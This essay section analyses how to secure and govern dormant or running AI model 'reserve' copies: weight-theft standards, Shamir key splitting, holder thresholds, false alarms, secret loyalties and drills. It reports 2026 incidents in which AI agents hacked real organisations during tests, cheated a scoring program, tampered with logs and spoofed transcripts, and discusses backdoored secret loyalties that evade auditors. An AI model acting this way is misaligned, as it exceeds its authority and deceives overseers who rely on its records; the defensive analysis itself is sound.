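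### RAND's levels and the SL5 standard

The usual scale for judging protection against theft comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report that RAND and the security company Irregular worked on together. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. It sorts attackers by their resources into five classes, which Irregular's summary describes as ranging from opportunistic criminals to highly resourced states. It also identifies 38 distinct ways to attack and sets out five security levels, each meant to withstand a stronger class of attacker than the last.

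Some of this should be easier for a dormant reserve than for an AI company. RAND assumed that models have to be available online, which makes them hard to isolate, but a dormant copy has no customers and so doesn't need to be online. However, the 2024 report covers only theft, not keeping the model available, so a reserve could score perfectly on its scale and still fail the always requirement.

Thiergart and colleagues turn the fifth level into a detailed draft standard, SL5, which does include availability among its aims. The computers that can read the weights sit in isolated "weight enclaves" and run only signed software from an approved list. Two authorised people must be present at all times in the rooms that hold protected systems, and operations on the weights or their keys need two approvals. The draft treats AI models that try to copy themselves out as a form of insider threat,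 but this first version contains no measures specific to them.

The standard also gives guards 15 minutes to respond to an alarm if the protected material is locked in an approved container, and five minutes if it is not. Within either limit, an intruder with access to a fast solid-state drive could copy an unencrypted one-terabyte model from it and leave the drive behind. An ordinary hard drive is so much slower to read that the intruder would have to steal the drive itself, and the custodians would see that it was missing.

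### Limiting what can leave

For running copies, the most distinctive rule in the SL5 draft is a physical cap on the data that can leave an enclave. The cap works even if nobody has noticed an intruder. Mistral Large 4's 1.05 terabytes (8.4 trillion bits) would take 2.3 hours to leave at a gigabit per second and 97 days at a megabit per second. The table assumes that an English word takes up six bytes.

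| Outbound limit | Time to leak 1.05 TB | Time to send a 10 GB repair file | Words of text per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.3 hours | 80 seconds | 20 million |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9.7 days | 2.2 hours | 200,000 |
| 1 Mbit/s | 97 days | 22 hours | 20,000 |
| 100 kbit/s | 2.7 years | 9 days | 2,000 |

Even the strictest of these limits would barely affect a copy that only gives written advice. But 97 days isn't long for the attackers Thiergart and colleagues have in mind, who might work for years. A thief could also store each weight in half as many bits, with some loss of quality, and finish in 49 days. The draft leaves the exact limit open and also calls for monitoring.

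According to the draft, the cap on outgoing data works best when the model is much larger than anything it needs to send. A restoration copy might not meet that condition, because it would have to send out repaired software. At a megabit per second, sending a different 10-gigabyte file to each of ten hospitals would take more than nine days. The controllers could instead send the files on drives, after checking that the files contained no model weights.

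Moving data between enclaves raises a similar difficulty. Transfers above the cap have to go on encrypted drives, which Thiergart and colleagues say may make it infeasible to train one model at several sites. They speculate that the sites could instead exchange updates by daily physical delivery, but they list the problem as an open question. This problem doesn't affect dormant copies, but running copies that learned from one another would need constant courier traffic, which could reveal their locations. Designers who want running copies would do better to let each one work alone.

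### What laboratories achieve in 2026

No public evidence shows that any AI company has reached SL5. The task force behind the draft, which includes engineers from leading laboratories, aims to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. It wants companies to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to, but construction and chip development have to begin years earlier. Thiergart and colleagues also find gaps in today's AI chips. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, rely on the main processor for some of their isolation, whereas under the draft each AI chip should protect itself.

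Gekker and colleagues report that Microsoft and OpenAI, and Amazon and Anthropic, are working to bring protected processors into everyday use. They also describe a large gap between demonstrations and working systems. Commercial testers can imitate persistent criminal groups and some capable states, but none can fully imitate a state that devotes its best resources to an attack. A company could pass every test it can buy and still not know whether it would withstand such an attack. Some of the researchers work for Irregular, which sells security assessments, and they disclose that their recommendations could bring it business. Admitting the limits of commercial testing is inconvenient for such a company, so this finding is probably sincere.

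Public promises are no more reassuring. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies against standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The median was 18% overall and 21% for the part that includes protection against theft. These scores measure written commitments, so a company's actual security could be better or worse.

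Anyone who built a reserve in 2026 would be copying weights from organisations that may not be secure themselves. Locking the reserve copy won't keep the model from a thief who already has it.

### What a thief gains

Human thieves mainly gain a model's capabilities without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights* cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. For a tiny fraction of the original cost, a thief could retrain a stolen aligned model into an unaligned one. If retraining can remove safeguards against misuse, it can probably also remove much of a model's reluctance to harm people, though the evidence concerns only the safeguards.

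An unaligned AI might gain little capability from a stolen copy older than itself, but it could use the copy to find attacks that work on the reserve. It could test millions of messages against the stolen weights until it found one that made the model misbehave, then send that message to every copy in the reserve. The controllers wouldn't know the message existed, and they might trust the reserve more than any other system still working.

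The attacker could also impersonate the reserve. A stolen copy would answer questions just as the real reserve would, so people could not tell them apart by talking to them. They would need a signature that only the reserve's hardware could make. The SL5 draft requires AI chips to have identity keys built in by the manufacturer. These keys could provide that signature if the controllers kept a trustworthy list of their own chips. A hospital receiving repair instructions in an emergency would also need a way to check the signature without relying on a compromised network.

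A reserve could avoid much of the harm from theft by storing a model that its developer has already published. *Securing AI Model Weights* notes that securing particular copies of such a model no longer has any value. The controllers could then leave the copies unencrypted, which would remove the danger of a lost key, and keep more of them. They would still have to make sure that nobody had replaced the file with an altered one. However, an unaligned AI could study the model from the day of its release. That would be a serious weakness in a fighting reserve, but a restoration copy that works offline, on files chosen by engineers, would give the attacker fewer chances to exploit what it had learned.

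## Deciding who can activate the reserve, and what happens if they are gone

If the controllers encrypt a dormant copy and keep the key elsewhere, whoever can obtain the key decides whether the copy runs. A single key-holder might die or take a bribe. If five people each hold a complete key, they are unlikely to all die at once, but any one of them could start the reserve alone.

### Splitting the key

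*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) shows how to divide a secret into n pieces so that any k of them recover it, while k − 1 pieces reveal nothing about it. Shamir called this a threshold scheme. Ordinary locks can do something similar, but clumsily. In a textbook puzzle he mentions, eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only if at least six of them are present, which requires 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist.

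Shamir's method needs only one number per person. Two points fix a straight line, three fix a parabola, and in general k points fix a polynomial of degree k − 1, a curve whose formula contains no power of x higher than k − 1. To let any two people recover a secret, the person splitting it draws a random straight line whose height at x = 0 is the secret, then gives each person the line's height at a different nonzero x.

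Suppose the secret is 4 and the line is 4 + 3x. Five holders get the line's values at steps 1 to 5, which are 7, 10, 13, 16 and 19. If the first and third holders meet, they can work out that the line rises by 6 over two steps, or 3 a step, so it started at 4. The first holder alone knows only that the line passes through 7 at step 1, and a line through that point could have started anywhere.

With ordinary numbers, one piece might give a hint about the secret. If the slope were always a positive whole number, the first holder would know that the secret was less than 7. Shamir therefore keeps only the remainder after dividing by a prime number. If the prime is 17, the fifth piece becomes 2, and the secret can be anything from 0 to 16. Each of those 17 secrets fits the first holder's piece with exactly one slope, and all the slopes are equally likely, so the piece gives no information about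 which secret is correct. The same is true of k − 1 pieces of a more complicated curve, so more computing power doesn't help an attacker who has too few pieces.

Each piece of a key is at most as long as the key itself, so the controllers can easily give each site its own key and each holder a piece of every key. Opening one copy then doesn't unlock the others. The controllers can also replace the pieces without changing the key, by drawing a new curve from the same starting value. Old and new pieces don't work together. If the controllers replace the pieces every year and the holders destroy their old ones, a thief who steals one piece a year never collects a usable set, and a former holder who secretly kept a piece can't use it.

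To use the key, the holders put their pieces into a device that rebuilds the key and later erases it. Shamir points out that the device contains no secret beforehand, so nobody has to protect it from inspection. The controllers of a reserve would still have to protect the device from tampering, since an altered one could keep the key.

One false piece produces the wrong key, so a holder under threat can pretend to cooperate, but a traitor can also block a legitimate order. If more than k holders respond, the device can try different combinations of pieces until one opens the file. With nine pieces and k = 4, there are only 126 combinations.

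### How many holders must agree

Suppose five people each hold one piece. Each has a 0.2 chance of being unreachable when the rightful controllers need them, and a 0.05 chance of being compromised, meaning an attacker can use their piece. What happens to one holder does not affect the others.

If k is 2, a rightful order fails when fewer than two holders are reachable, which has probability 0.2⁵ + 5 × 0.8 × 0.2⁴, or about 0.7%. A wrongful order succeeds when at least two holders are compromised, which has probability 1 − 0.95⁵ − 5 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴, or about 2.3%. The table gives the results for other rules, using the same invented inputs.

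| Holders | Pieces needed | Rightful order fails | Wrongful order succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.03% | 22.6% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 3 | 5.8% | 0.12% |
| 5 | 4 | 26% | 0.003% |
| 9 | 4 | 0.31% | 0.064% |
| 9 | 5 | 2.0% | 0.003% |

With five holders, requiring three pieces instead of two makes a wrongful order about twenty times less likely to succeed, but a rightful one nearly nine times more likely to fail. With nine holders and k = 4, both errors are less likely than under either five-holder rule. On average, 7.2 of the nine holders are reachable and 0.45 are compromised, so a threshold of four is well below the number reachable and well above the number compromised.

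With a threshold of four of nine, however, two separate groups of four could each activate the reserve and give it contradictory orders, which is a real danger if a government has split. *The Load, Capacity, and Availability of Quorum Systems* describes a rule from computer networks that prevents this by letting a group act only if it has more than half of the votes. Any two such groups share at least one member, so contradictory orders would require somebody to support both sides. For nine holders the rule means k = 5, which is also the threshold Shamir recommends for robust storage of a key. The failure rate rises to 2.0%, which seems a reasonable tradeoff.

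Giving each holder a deputy with a duplicate piece is less effective than giving each deputy a different piece. Suppose five holders and five deputies face the same risks as before. With duplicate pieces and k = 3, a rightful order fails 0.06% of the time and a wrongful one succeeds 0.8% of the time. With ten different pieces and k = 4, a rightful order fails slightly more often, 0.09% of the time, but a wrongful one succeeds only 0.10% of the time, about an eighth as often.

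### Reliable circuits from unreliable relays

Engineers met this problem in relays long before anyone shared keys. A relay is a switch operated by an electric current, and it can fail by staying open when it should close or by closing when it should stay open. In *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays*, Moore and Shannon (1956) proved that enough relays in the right arrangement make a circuit as reliable as anyone wants, however unreliable the relays are, as long as each is more likely to close when it should than when it shouldn't. If the two were equally likely, the relay's position would carry no information.

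Two relays in series protect against false closing, because both must close to complete the circuit, while two in parallel protect against failure to close, because either can complete it. Suppose a relay makes each kind of error 10% of the time. Four relays, arranged as two parallel branches of two in series, fail to close 3.6% of the time and close falsely 2.0% of the time. Replacing each of the four with a copy of the whole circuit produces a 16-relay circuit that fails to close 0.5% of the time and closes falsely 0.08% of the time.

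John von Neumann had earlier proposed duplicating whole logic gates, the small circuits that computers are built from, and combining their results, partly by voting. Drăgoi, Cowell and colleagues write in *How Reliable are Compositions of Series and Parallel Networks Compared with Hammocks?* that Moore and Shannon's method needs 100 to 1,000 times less duplication. The parts that count the votes can also fail, a problem that Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, compares to the old question of who will watch the watchman. In a reserve, the device that combines the pieces has the same role as the parts that count the votes. Nine honest holders can't protect against a tampered device, so each site should have its own device as well as its own key.

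As *Brick-wall lattice paths and applications (2018)* explains, Moore and Shannon treated the relays as independent, each with the same chance of closing. Key-holders, like storage sites, are unlikely to be so independent. If there is a 2% chance that one event makes all of them unreachable, a rightful order will fail at least 2% of the time, even with a thousand holders.

Averages can also hide the problem. Suppose all the holders are reachable in two-thirds of emergencies, but in the other third each has a 60% chance of being out of reach. Each holder's average chance of being out of reach is still 20%, as in the table, yet the five-of-nine rule fails 24% of the time instead of 2.0%. The controllers need the reserve mainly in the worst emergencies, so they should base their estimates on those.

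### Holders under attack

Under the five-of-nine rule, an unaligned AI that knew the holders' names could disable the reserve by killing five of them or take it over by gaining control of five. It would presumably target the easiest five. Keeping the names secret helps, but the holders have to be able to find one another in a disaster.

Someone can coerce holders through their families, as happened to the two Northern Irish bank managers whose families were kidnapped. Persuasion is harder to notice because the holder still believes the decision is their own. If all nine come from one agency and share its worldview, one good argument might win over most of them. The controllers should therefore choose people with different employers, politics and sources of news. Vetting would also help, and Gekker and colleagues include vetting for people with access to sensitive AI capabilities among their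 priorities.

Preventing impersonation requires authentication, or proof of who sent an order, and the standard tool for this is a digital signature. The sender uses a private key to compute a number from the message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the number belongs to that message and that private key. An order to a reserve could carry signatures from at least five holders and name the site, the task and an expiry date. It should also have a serial number, so that an attacker can't record a genuine order and send it again.

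A signature proves that somebody used a private key, but not that the owner was free, sober or correctly informed. An AI that imitated the president in video calls to nine holders might get them all to contribute to the signature in good faith, without stealing any keys. The threshold would then offer little protection, because all nine would be relying on the same false evidence.

Each holder therefore needs a separate way to check that the emergency is real, such as visiting an office in person or asking a colleague about something they never discussed electronically. The holders could also insist on meeting. Travel might take a day or two, and a restoration reserve can usually wait that long, but a meeting would let an attacker strike everyone at once. Meeting in twos and threes and taking their pieces to the site separately would be safer.

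### If too few holders survive

If fewer than k holders are left and there is no other arrangement, the encrypted copy is useless. The controllers could accept that risk or prepare a way to start the reserve without the holders.

Leaders could leave sealed instructions, like the British prime minister's letters to submarine commanders. The instructions could authorise whoever opened them to repair hospitals and power stations but forbid attacks on other countries. If the leaders signed them, a copy of the AI could also check, once running, whether they had approved a task. But activating the reserve also requires a key. If the key is in the envelope, the person guarding it can activate the reserve, whatever the instructions say.

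Pre-delegation would give local custodians both the drive and the key. As with nuclear commanders, their integrity would be the main safeguard. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, reports that Britain declined American coded locks because it trusted its military's professionalism. The people guarding a reserve would be observed less than a submarine crew. Splitting each site's key among three local people, any two of whom could use it, would be safer than giving it to one.

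The controllers could instead let the rules change after a long silence from them. Perimeter, the Soviet system, did this for nuclear weapons, though it also checked for signs of an attack. A dormant copy can't notice the silence, so a timer or a person would have to. An attacker could then trigger activation by cutting communications. If the controllers' all-clear messages were unsigned, the attacker could also forge them to keep the reserve switched off after the controllers were dead.

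A safer version would lower the threshold without starting the reserve. Each site could keep one extra piece of its key in a safe that opens if nobody resets its mechanical timer for a week. Under the five-of-nine rule, the custodians would then need only four holders. Using the table's figures, the chance of failure would fall from 2.0% to 0.31%, and the chance of a wrongful order succeeding would rise from 0.003% to 0.064%. A false alarm would do much less harm, because starting the reserve would still take four holders. Anyone who broke into the safe early would gain only one piece.

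For a dormant restoration reserve, a timed safe with signed instructions is probably best, since a week's delay is bearable after a disaster that has killed most of the holders. A fighting reserve could hardly wait that long, so its designers would lean towards giving local custodians complete keys or letting the AI decide.

### Letting the copy judge its orders

Unlike a nuclear weapon, a running copy could examine an order and refuse it, as the weapon's handlers can. But it can do so only after somebody has switched it on, so this check can limit what the copy does but can't replace the lock.

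*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a study from the research organisation Forethought, makes the best case for it. Davidson and colleagues point out that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to help. AI systems loyal to one person could replace those people and remove the restraint they provide. The study recommends that developers adopt rules that prevent AI systems from assisting coups, including a rule that the systems follow the law.

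After a disaster, a reserve might be the most capable AI left in the country, and anyone who gathered enough pieces of the key could use it to take power. They might do so with good intentions. Davidson and colleagues observe that people may seize power because they believe holding back would lead to a global catastrophe, and a key-holder could easily believe this during one. A copy of the AI that refused to help would restrain them much as a reluctant army might.

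Whether letting copies refuse orders is worthwhile depends on the errors it adds. Suppose a copy refuses 80% of wrongful orders but also mistakenly refuses 5% of rightful ones. Adding this check to the two-of-five rule would reduce successful wrongful orders from 2.3% to 0.45% but increase failures from 0.7% to 5.6%. Requiring a third holder instead would be better, because it would cause about as many failures and let through only a quarter as many wrongful orders.

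The copy is more useful when the holders fail together. If one trick has a 1% chance of working on all nine holders, no threshold can reduce wrongful successes below 1%, but adding the copy could reduce them to 0.2%. Under the five-of-nine rule, it would also raise failures from 2.0% to 6.9%. The 0.2% figure assumes that the trick doesn't also work on the copy, but an AI that can deceive nine suspicious people might well deceive an older model that has never been outside its server.

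Mistaken refusals could be common for the same reason. An isolated copy sees only the evidence that people give it. If a junior minister claims to be acting head of government, the copy may have no way to tell whether more senior officials are dead, and the law may not say clearly who comes next. A usurper would have prepared convincing papers, while a genuine official in a shelter might have none. The controllers couldn't get a second opinion from an identical copy, since it would probably refuse for the same reason.

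Refusal also conflicts with the idea that an aligned AI lets the humans it serves correct it. To resist a usurper's corrections, the copy must decide for itself which humans it serves. If it gets this wrong, it will resist the people who could fix the mistake.

A determined usurper, like a thief, might also retrain the copy to overcome its refusal. Refusal would therefore mainly delay the usurper unless the weights never leave sealed hardware, such as the secure module that Gekker and colleagues propose.

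### Secret loyalties

A copy might also refuse because it serves someone else. According to a definition by Kwon and colleagues, summarised in Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a model has a secret loyalty if someone intentionally made it advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing this. The actor could be a foreign government or an executive at the company that built the model. Davidson and colleagues consider company leaders the greatest danger. A chief executive could tell the company's AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal, and that generation could do the same to its successors without any other person knowing.

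Secret loyalties range from a fixed trigger that produces a fixed action to a model that continually judges when and how to help its hidden master. In the simplest case, a reserve copy might obey any order that contained a certain phrase. A copy that used its own judgement could reject orders from its master's rivals on grounds that sounded legal. The more freedom the controllers give a copy to judge legitimacy, the more easily it could hide this favouritism.

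In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues say that people can already train secret loyalties into openly available models in a form that evades auditors who can only ask questions. They also mention a leading model in public use that regularly consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. *FAI's Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes an experiment in which auditors found a planted goal only when they had the model's weights and training data. A reserve's controllers would have the weights but might have to ask the developer for the data.

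These examples are much weaker than the danger Davidson and colleagues worry about. A commenter on *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that subtly favouring somebody is very different from reasoning strategically on their behalf. Nobody seems to have shown a model doing the second convincingly over a long period, but a reserve copy might need to do it only once, on the day it was activated.

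Dormant storage offers some protection against secret loyalties, because a copy frozen before a developer introduced one won't have it. The controllers could lose that protection if they replaced every old copy with the latest version. Davidson and colleagues also recommend that governments buy military AI from several providers and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. A reserve could follow both rules by storing models from different developers and preventing any one person from obtaining five pieces of a key.

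The controllers could also reduce how much the copy has to judge. It could decide whether a task is on the signed list instead of deciding who the lawful president is. Checking a hospital's software for tampering does little harm even if a usurper asks for it, and helping to arrest judges is wrong whoever gives the order. The copy should be able to refuse a task and explain why, but not to start itself, choose new controllers or prevent people from switching it off. The controllers would then be free to try a different model if it refused by mistake. This approach works well for restoration, but in a fight against another AI, the controllers couldn't write a useful list in advance, and the copy would have to judge far more for itself.

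### Loosening control in a crisis

The controllers may abandon their peacetime rules when they become frightened. Nuclear states face the same temptation. *NC3 and Crisis Instability* (Press, 2019) says that a country with a vulnerable arsenal may put it on higher alert, scatter it and let more people launch. An enemy could still prevent the scattered weapons from being launched by killing the leaders, so the ability to launch has to move with the weapons, which makes unauthorised use more likely.

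Command systems may be easier to attack than the weapons they control. Press estimates that an attacker would have to hit about 500 targets to destroy America's nuclear delivery systems, but that the country probably has only a few dozen critical command sites. Even if hitting those sites only delayed a response, the attacker could gain time to reach the weapons. A reserve might have the same weakness if it had twenty well-hidden drives that became useless when the only five people who could activate them died.

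Arceneaux classifies states by when they pass on the ability to use their weapons. Russia and North Korea appear to do this early in a crisis, while China waits until much later. Russia keeps warheads apart from its ballistic missiles in peacetime, but early in a crisis it would probably move the warheads from its twelve central stores to bases and remove their coded locks. North Korea may have no such locks.

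Arceneaux sees three dangers in loosening control early. The preparations may look like an attack and provoke one. Military officers gain influence just when political leaders most need to restrain them. The change also happens as everyone becomes less certain about what is going on. An opponent could therefore make nuclear use more likely by approaching one of Russia's red lines without crossing it.

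A restoration reserve should face less of this pressure. Press explains that a country that only wants to retaliate needs to get one simple order to its forces. Pakistan, Russia and North Korea want to be able to use nuclear weapons to stop a conventional war, so their leaders must also follow the fighting, choose targets and keep negotiating. Even modest damage to their communications might frighten them into loosening control. A restoration reserve also needs only one simple order, and a hidden drive can stay off for another week without harm. A fighting reserve would need continuous contact with its controllers, so its situation would be much closer to that of Pakistan, Russia and North Korea.

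If three of nine holders died in a week, two more deaths would lock the reserve, and the survivors would still be tempted to send complete keys to every site. An unaligned AI could kill the three to provoke this, then target the least careful custodian. Sending the keys would also be hard to undo, because a custodian who has had both the drive and the key could have kept an unlocked copy.

It would be better to replace the dead holders and issue new pieces, which restores the margin without lowering the threshold. The controllers should choose the replacements in advance and practise the procedure. They would need to carry it out while at least five holders were still alive and reachable, because four could not recover the key unless an extra piece was kept in a safe.

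## Preventing activation by mistake

Five honest key-holders could still start the reserve if they all believed a false alarm. A drill or repair could also turn into a real activation, and a copy that its controllers rightly started could exceed its orders. The history of American missile warning includes well-documented false alarms and tests that went live. The evidence about AI systems exceeding their orders comes mostly from the summer of 2026.

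### False missile warnings in 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a mass Soviet launch. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reprints an account of how the warning reached Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. At three in the morning he heard in a call to his home that some 250 missiles were on their way, and then in a second call that the number was 2,200. He was a minute from ringing the president when he heard in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches.

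The missiles were simulated. NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the data somehow reached the live display. NORAD could not reproduce the failure. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake, but the National Security Archive calls that account a distortion.

Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, but the president was not aboard. Defence Secretary Harold Brown explained the alarm to Carter in a memo that accompanies *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a note by Odom, a White House military aide. Officers at two other command posts had noticed within a minute that something was wrong, because the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no attack. They and their colleagues dismissed the warning in less than six minutes, and Brown said no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert.

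A faulty chip worth 46 cents caused the next serious alarm, on 3 June 1980. NORAD checked its lines to other command posts by constantly sending them messages in the format of an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip changed some of the zeros to twos. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), reports that a display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, then more 18 seconds later. The duty officer sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. NORAD's staff said they had detected no launches, but they could not see what their own equipment was transmitting.

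Within minutes, officers at all the command posts had decided that the data were wrong. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. The duty officer at the Pentagon nevertheless called a higher-level conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Calling it set off further preparations, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was happening.

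Three days later, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. The false warnings came back, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had corrected the machines' error. But *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, says the false messages nearly caused an international crisis, and in 1985 GAO testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Scott Sagan argues that the same errors could have had worse results during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. He seems right, because the officers' good judgement depended partly on having no other reason to expect an attack.

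### How often an alarm would be real

An AI takeover might produce no sign as distinctive as the heat of a rocket launch, so the controllers of a reserve might have to rely on signs that can have innocent causes, such as strange network traffic or machines that stop obeying their owners.

Suppose that a takeover begins on one day in 100,000, and that a detector catches 95% of takeovers but also gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Over a million days, the detector would catch about 9.5 of the ten expected takeovers and give about 100 false alarms. Only about 9% of its alarms would be real (9.5 ÷ 109.5).

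The controllers could install a second detector with the same error rates. The table uses invented inputs to show how the results depend on whether the controllers wait for both detectors to raise an alarm and on how many false alarms the detectors share.

| What counts as an alarm | Takeovers caught | Average time between false alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 95% | 27 years | 9% |
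| Either of two detectors | 99.8% | 14 years | 5% |
| Both, with independent errors | 90% | 270,000 years | 99.9% |
| Both, if a tenth of each one's false alarms affect the other | 90% | 270 years | 47% |
| Both, if half do | 90% | 55 years | 15% |

Waiting for both detectors makes the "always" requirement harder to meet, because the controllers miss 10% of takeovers instead of 5%. They can almost always believe an alarm from both, but only if the detectors' errors are independent. If the detectors share half of their false alarms, the second one adds very little.

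The American system used two kinds of sensor for this reason. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine, while radars track the missile itself. But the false data of June 1980 came from communications equipment, not from the sensors. It helped the officers that each command post also received some sensor data directly rather than through NORAD. A reserve would likewise need separate routes for its evidence as well as separate detectors. One source could be monitoring software, and another could be engineers who visit power stations and data centres and report in person. Two monitoring programs built on similar AI models would be a poor combination, because Kim and colleagues found that different models often make the same mistakes.

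Assuming one false alarm in 27 years is also optimistic. Hart and Goldwater list four high-level threat conferences in the 21 months before their report. None involved an attack, though one followed a real Soviet training launch. At that rate, with the other figures unchanged, only about one alarm in 650 would be real. At a lower level, officers held 1,544 routine conferences in 1979 and another 78 about possible threats. Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote of false alerts that there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me". False events continued after the repairs, according to GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, a summary of the 1985 testimony.

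An alarm is more credible in a crisis. If the chance of a takeover on a given day rose to one in 1,000 and false alarms remained as rare as before, a single detector's alarm would be real about 90% of the time. But false alarms would probably become more common, because networks would be overloaded and staff frightened. An unaligned AI could also cause false alarms deliberately, to see which buildings the controllers hurried to or to teach them to ignore the next alarm. Hart and Goldwater raised a similar worry when they asked whether the officers of 1980 could have handled a real attack that began with erroneous data.

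The senators also recommended separating the people who decide whether the country is under attack from the people who respond, though they admitted that hardly anyone had formally studied the question. A reserve could follow this advice by keeping the key-holders out of the group that runs the detectors. The holders would then have less reason to defend a detector, because they would not have chosen it. However, this would make "always" harder to achieve, because it adds another handover of information that could fail in a disaster.

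### Knowing who is attacking

A correct alarm can still lead to a mistaken order if the controllers blame the wrong attacker. In the first half of RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises, players faced a deadly cyberattack without yet knowing who was behind it. Smith and colleagues reported in October 2025 that if the attacker was China, players regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks, which they could hardly seek while moving against China. They also wanted to know whether the attack was deliberate or accidental, and much of the evidence would belong to the private companies whose networks it had hit.

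These exercises can't show how long it would take to identify a real attacker, because the organisers deliberately withheld the answer. They do show that experienced officials thought a lot depended on knowing who the attacker was, which is a reason to prepare orders that make sense whoever is responsible. The players themselves looked for such "no-regret" steps, and one they chose was to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

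A restoration copy would fit that approach, because a hospital needs clean software whether its attacker was a government, a terrorist group or an AI. A fighting copy would not, because its controllers might start a war or lose the ally they most needed if they sent it against computers in China after mistaking a Chinese operation for a rogue AI, or a rogue AI for a Chinese operation.

### Tests that reach the real world

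In 2026 AI models attacked live systems that they took to be simulated, the reverse of the 1979 incident in which a simulated attack appeared on a live display. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) discloses that its Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic found this in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. It had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

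In the most serious case, a model extracted credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's real data. The earliest incident happened in April, but Anthropic did not look for such cases until July, after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. The two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real in all four of its runs and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 suspected it but concluded again that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026, which it took as evidence that somebody had staged the scene. A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from these three incidents, which were not a controlled comparison.

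Anthropic considers the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. It has an interest in that conclusion because it sells these models, but the open connection and the false instructions support it. They do less to explain why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising a real company.

Mythos 5's mistake about the date is especially relevant to a dormant copy. After three years in storage, a model would find that the date was not what it expected. It might then mistake a real emergency for a drill and act carelessly with hospitals. A reserve's safeguards should therefore work regardless of what the copy believes about its situation.

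The comparison has limits. Anthropic's models were instructed to break into something, and they ran without the monitoring and filters that protect the public versions. Drills for a restoration copy would involve no attacks, though drills for a fighting copy would look much like these tests. The figure of six runs in 141,006 also doesn't give a useful accident rate for drills, because four of the six came from the same test, and a badly configured drill could go wrong every time it ran.

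### Running copies that exceed their orders

An intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, prompted Anthropic's review. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by METR, describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026) reports, in a summary with the same title, that about 1,200 agents took part in the wider activity between 7 and 13 July, each in its own sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from other systems. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on the test they were taking. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheating, and some tried to tamper with logs.

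According to METR's figures, reported in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and about 700 joined the attack. They apparently wanted to understand how the scoring program worked. Spoofed transcripts made up 7% of those the investigators examined, so the records of the agents' actions were not fully reliable.

These agents' behaviour gives designers reason to doubt that copies in separate sandboxes will act separately, and that controllers can learn what a copy did by reading its own records. It doesn't show that a copy would act against its controllers after they activated it, because none of these agents was a reserve copy and nobody had checked them for service in an emergency. A copy assigned to restore a power grid could still exceed its authority without any change in its goals, if it decided that the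 task required access nobody had given it.

Sites that run copies should therefore have no storage that more than one copy can write to. Separate equipment that the copies cannot control should record everything that leaves each site. Isolating the copies also makes the "always" requirement harder to meet, because copies that cannot share information will repeat one another's work and may give conflicting advice.

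### Keeping drills separate

After the 1979 alarm, Brown barred staff from connecting the test computer to the main warning system unless they coordinated it and gave notice. NORAD later installed a separate test centre, which GAO says cost $16 million. A reserve could do the same on a smaller scale. Staff would practise on a spare server with no network hardware, and the practice keys would not open any real copy.

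The drill also needs separate reporting lines. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980) describes a March 1980 test of a new radar in which a simulated target was confused with a real one. The radar was not yet in service, but that did not keep its test data separate from real warnings.

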